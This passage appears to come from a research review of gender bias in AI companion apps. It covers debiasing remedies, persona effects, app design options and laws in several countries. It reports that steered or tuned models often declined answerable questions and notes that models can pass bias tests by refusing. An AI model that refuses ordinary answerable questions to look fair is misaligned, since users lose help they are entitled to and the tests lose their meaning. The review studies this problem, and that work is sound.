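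Declining is correct on those questions, but the steered model also declined when it should have answered. It switched to "unknown" on 20.8 per cent of 1,500 questions that contained the answer and covered six kinds of bias. Its exam score fell from 54.5 to 31.8 per cent. Li and colleagues chose this setting as a stress test, and the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17 per cent of 99 settings. They also built a steering direction from the model's own choice between stereotyped and unstereotyped answers. This direction largely avoided these problems in Qwen, but it slightly increased the preference for stereotypes in Llama 3.2 3B.

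In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) similarly found, across 30 models and more than a million prompts, that ordinary tuning mainly made models abstain. A companion that changes the subject whenever gender comes up would do well on such tests, but its user might only find it evasive.

Steering can also lead a model to extend an insult about one gender to everyone. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a steered Gemma model was asked to correct the sentence "Boys are careless" and wrote "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility."

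Correction can also overshoot. Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B the reverse of common stereotypes, for instance that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The model then solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles that contradicted stereotypes but 80.5 per cent of those that fitted them. When they wrote "most" instead of "all", the two figures were nearly equal, at 96.6 and 95.4 per cent.

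It is harder to establish whether developers have overcorrected commercial models. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten recent models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00, but gave 7.00 for both when asked about torture. Llama 4 Scout always rejected the violence and DeepSeek V4-Flash always accepted it, whoever the victim was.

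People also tend to protect women more than men, so the models may have learned this difference from human writing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 cases in which models favoured female candidates in hiring and other decisions, and none in which they favoured male ones. It suggests overcorrection as a possible cause. It says a proper test would compare models before and after tuning, or cover both stereotypically male and female jobs, whereas its own hiring task covered only software engineers.

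### Remedies with a persona in place

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether a kind persona makes a model fairer, as some researchers had hoped. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in a trait such as honesty or agreeableness. The personas changed the tone of the models' writing, but seldom changed the difference in tone between groups. For example, if a kind persona raises the average positivity of texts about women from 0.2 to 0.5 and of texts about men from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap is still 0.1.

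Only a small minority of the 144 combinations of trait and subject showed a reliable change in that gap. In one of them, a disagreeable persona widened Llama's gender gap by 0.28. On the word association test, the models started close to the maximum score of 1 and mostly stayed there. Feng and colleagues used short personality descriptions and left open what effect a persona with a name and a gender would have.

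No published trial seems to have tested any of these remedies on a model playing a gendered companion, and there is reason to doubt that the results would carry over. When Bouchouchi and colleagues gave their tuned model a prompt that invited old-fashioned ideas about gender, the difference between occupations rose back to 0.39, close to the original 0.44. A user who describes a companion as a traditional housewife might unintentionally have the same effect. Because that user has asked for a stereotype, a fairer test would check whether the remedy still works for everything the description leaves out.

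A trial of whether a remedy still works when the model plays a persona would need four conditions: the model with and without the remedy, each with and without the persona. For example, a remedy might lower a bias score from 0.40 to 0.10 on the baseline model, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 when the model plays a girlfriend. Persona amplification, the gap between the two scores, would then grow from 0.10 to 0.35. A company that tested only the baseline would greatly overestimate how much the remedy reduced bias for users of the persona.

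### Changes to companion apps

Companies can also change what they offer, but the evidence for such changes is indirect because the audits and user studies described earlier did not compare an app before and after one.

A gender-neutral default would make users choose a companion's gender, as Apple did with Siri's voice, instead of starting them with a woman. Defaults matter because many people never change them. But users often attribute a gender to a chatbot that has none, and the model's replies may also imply one, so labelling a companion neutral would not guarantee that it comes across that way.

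Menus could include more body types at the same price and pair each gender with more varied jobs and temperaments. Baumler and Daumé's experiment with suggested female detectives gives some support for this. Personality options need testing as well. "Dark Triad" traits such as narcissism tended to go with more gender-stereotyped writing than socially desirable traits did in the 23,400 stories from six models covered by *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*.

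Companies could also design personas that keep their limits when a user tells them not to. Kindroid's companion did this in Diverting Hate's test, so it is feasible. A company could check its own personas by repeating the same script many times with female and male characters.

Platforms could review public characters before promoting them. Software can identify a character's gender fairly reliably, but even researchers found it hard to agree on whether a relationship was unequal, so automatic removal would lead to many mistakes. Changing how characters are ranked would be a milder step, because a domineering boyfriend character could stay on the site but appear less often on the front page.

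Critics can reasonably object that adults are entitled to their fantasies and that fiction needs unpleasant characters. Some Character.AI users complain about the filters. This objection is much stronger against removing characters than against neutral defaults and wider menus, which take nothing away from anyone. Fixed limits fall in between, since an adult may want to write a submissive character. An app could allow that and still have the companion step out of the role when the user seems distressed or asks it to stop.

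### Laws and official proposals

The laws that apply to companion apps mostly concern deception, self-harm, sexual images and children. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities such as age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also contains duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to label deepfakes. On gender, it only encourages voluntary codes of conduct that consider equality.

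Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, advised that the Act covers sites where users share chatbots they have made, which would include platforms like Character.AI. The Act made it illegal to share digitally altered explicit images but did not stop people from creating them, according to *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, a paper for UN Women by Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025).

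New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, to disclose that the companion is not human. California's law adds protections for minors, including against sexually explicit images. Other states have considered their own bills.

Besides the July 2026 rules that led companies to close companion services, China has broader measures on generative AI that have required providers since August 2023 to prevent discrimination on several grounds, including sex. Of the binding rules described here, this requirement comes closest to addressing gender stereotypes, but it does not mention them, and a regulator would have to decide whether a submissive girlfriend character counts as discrimination.

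UN Women wants governments to do more about gender bias in AI. Cerise and colleagues argue that AI "girlfriend" apps make male dominance seem normal. They call for checks before release to ensure that AI tools do not reproduce bias, and compare these checks to safety rules for food, toys and cars. They cite a count in which only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and 18 had substantial provisions on it.

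*Invisible No More*, by McGlynn and colleagues, calls for Britain to reform the Online Safety Act, criminal law and product safety law, and to pass its own AI Act, according to Durham University. Because the proposals address abuse, they would apply more readily to a chatbot that acts out rape or advises a stalker than to one that constantly praises women for being caring.

Checks before release would suit the parts of an app that a company controls, such as its defaults, menus and ready-made characters. They would miss characters that users write later, unless the company also tested how its model fills in a short character description. Regulators would have to choose a test and a passing score, and a model can pass some current tests by refusing to answer. A duty to test models with personas in place and publish the results, including refusals, would be easier to defend than a ban on stereotyped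 characters, because a ban would also cover much ordinary romance fiction.
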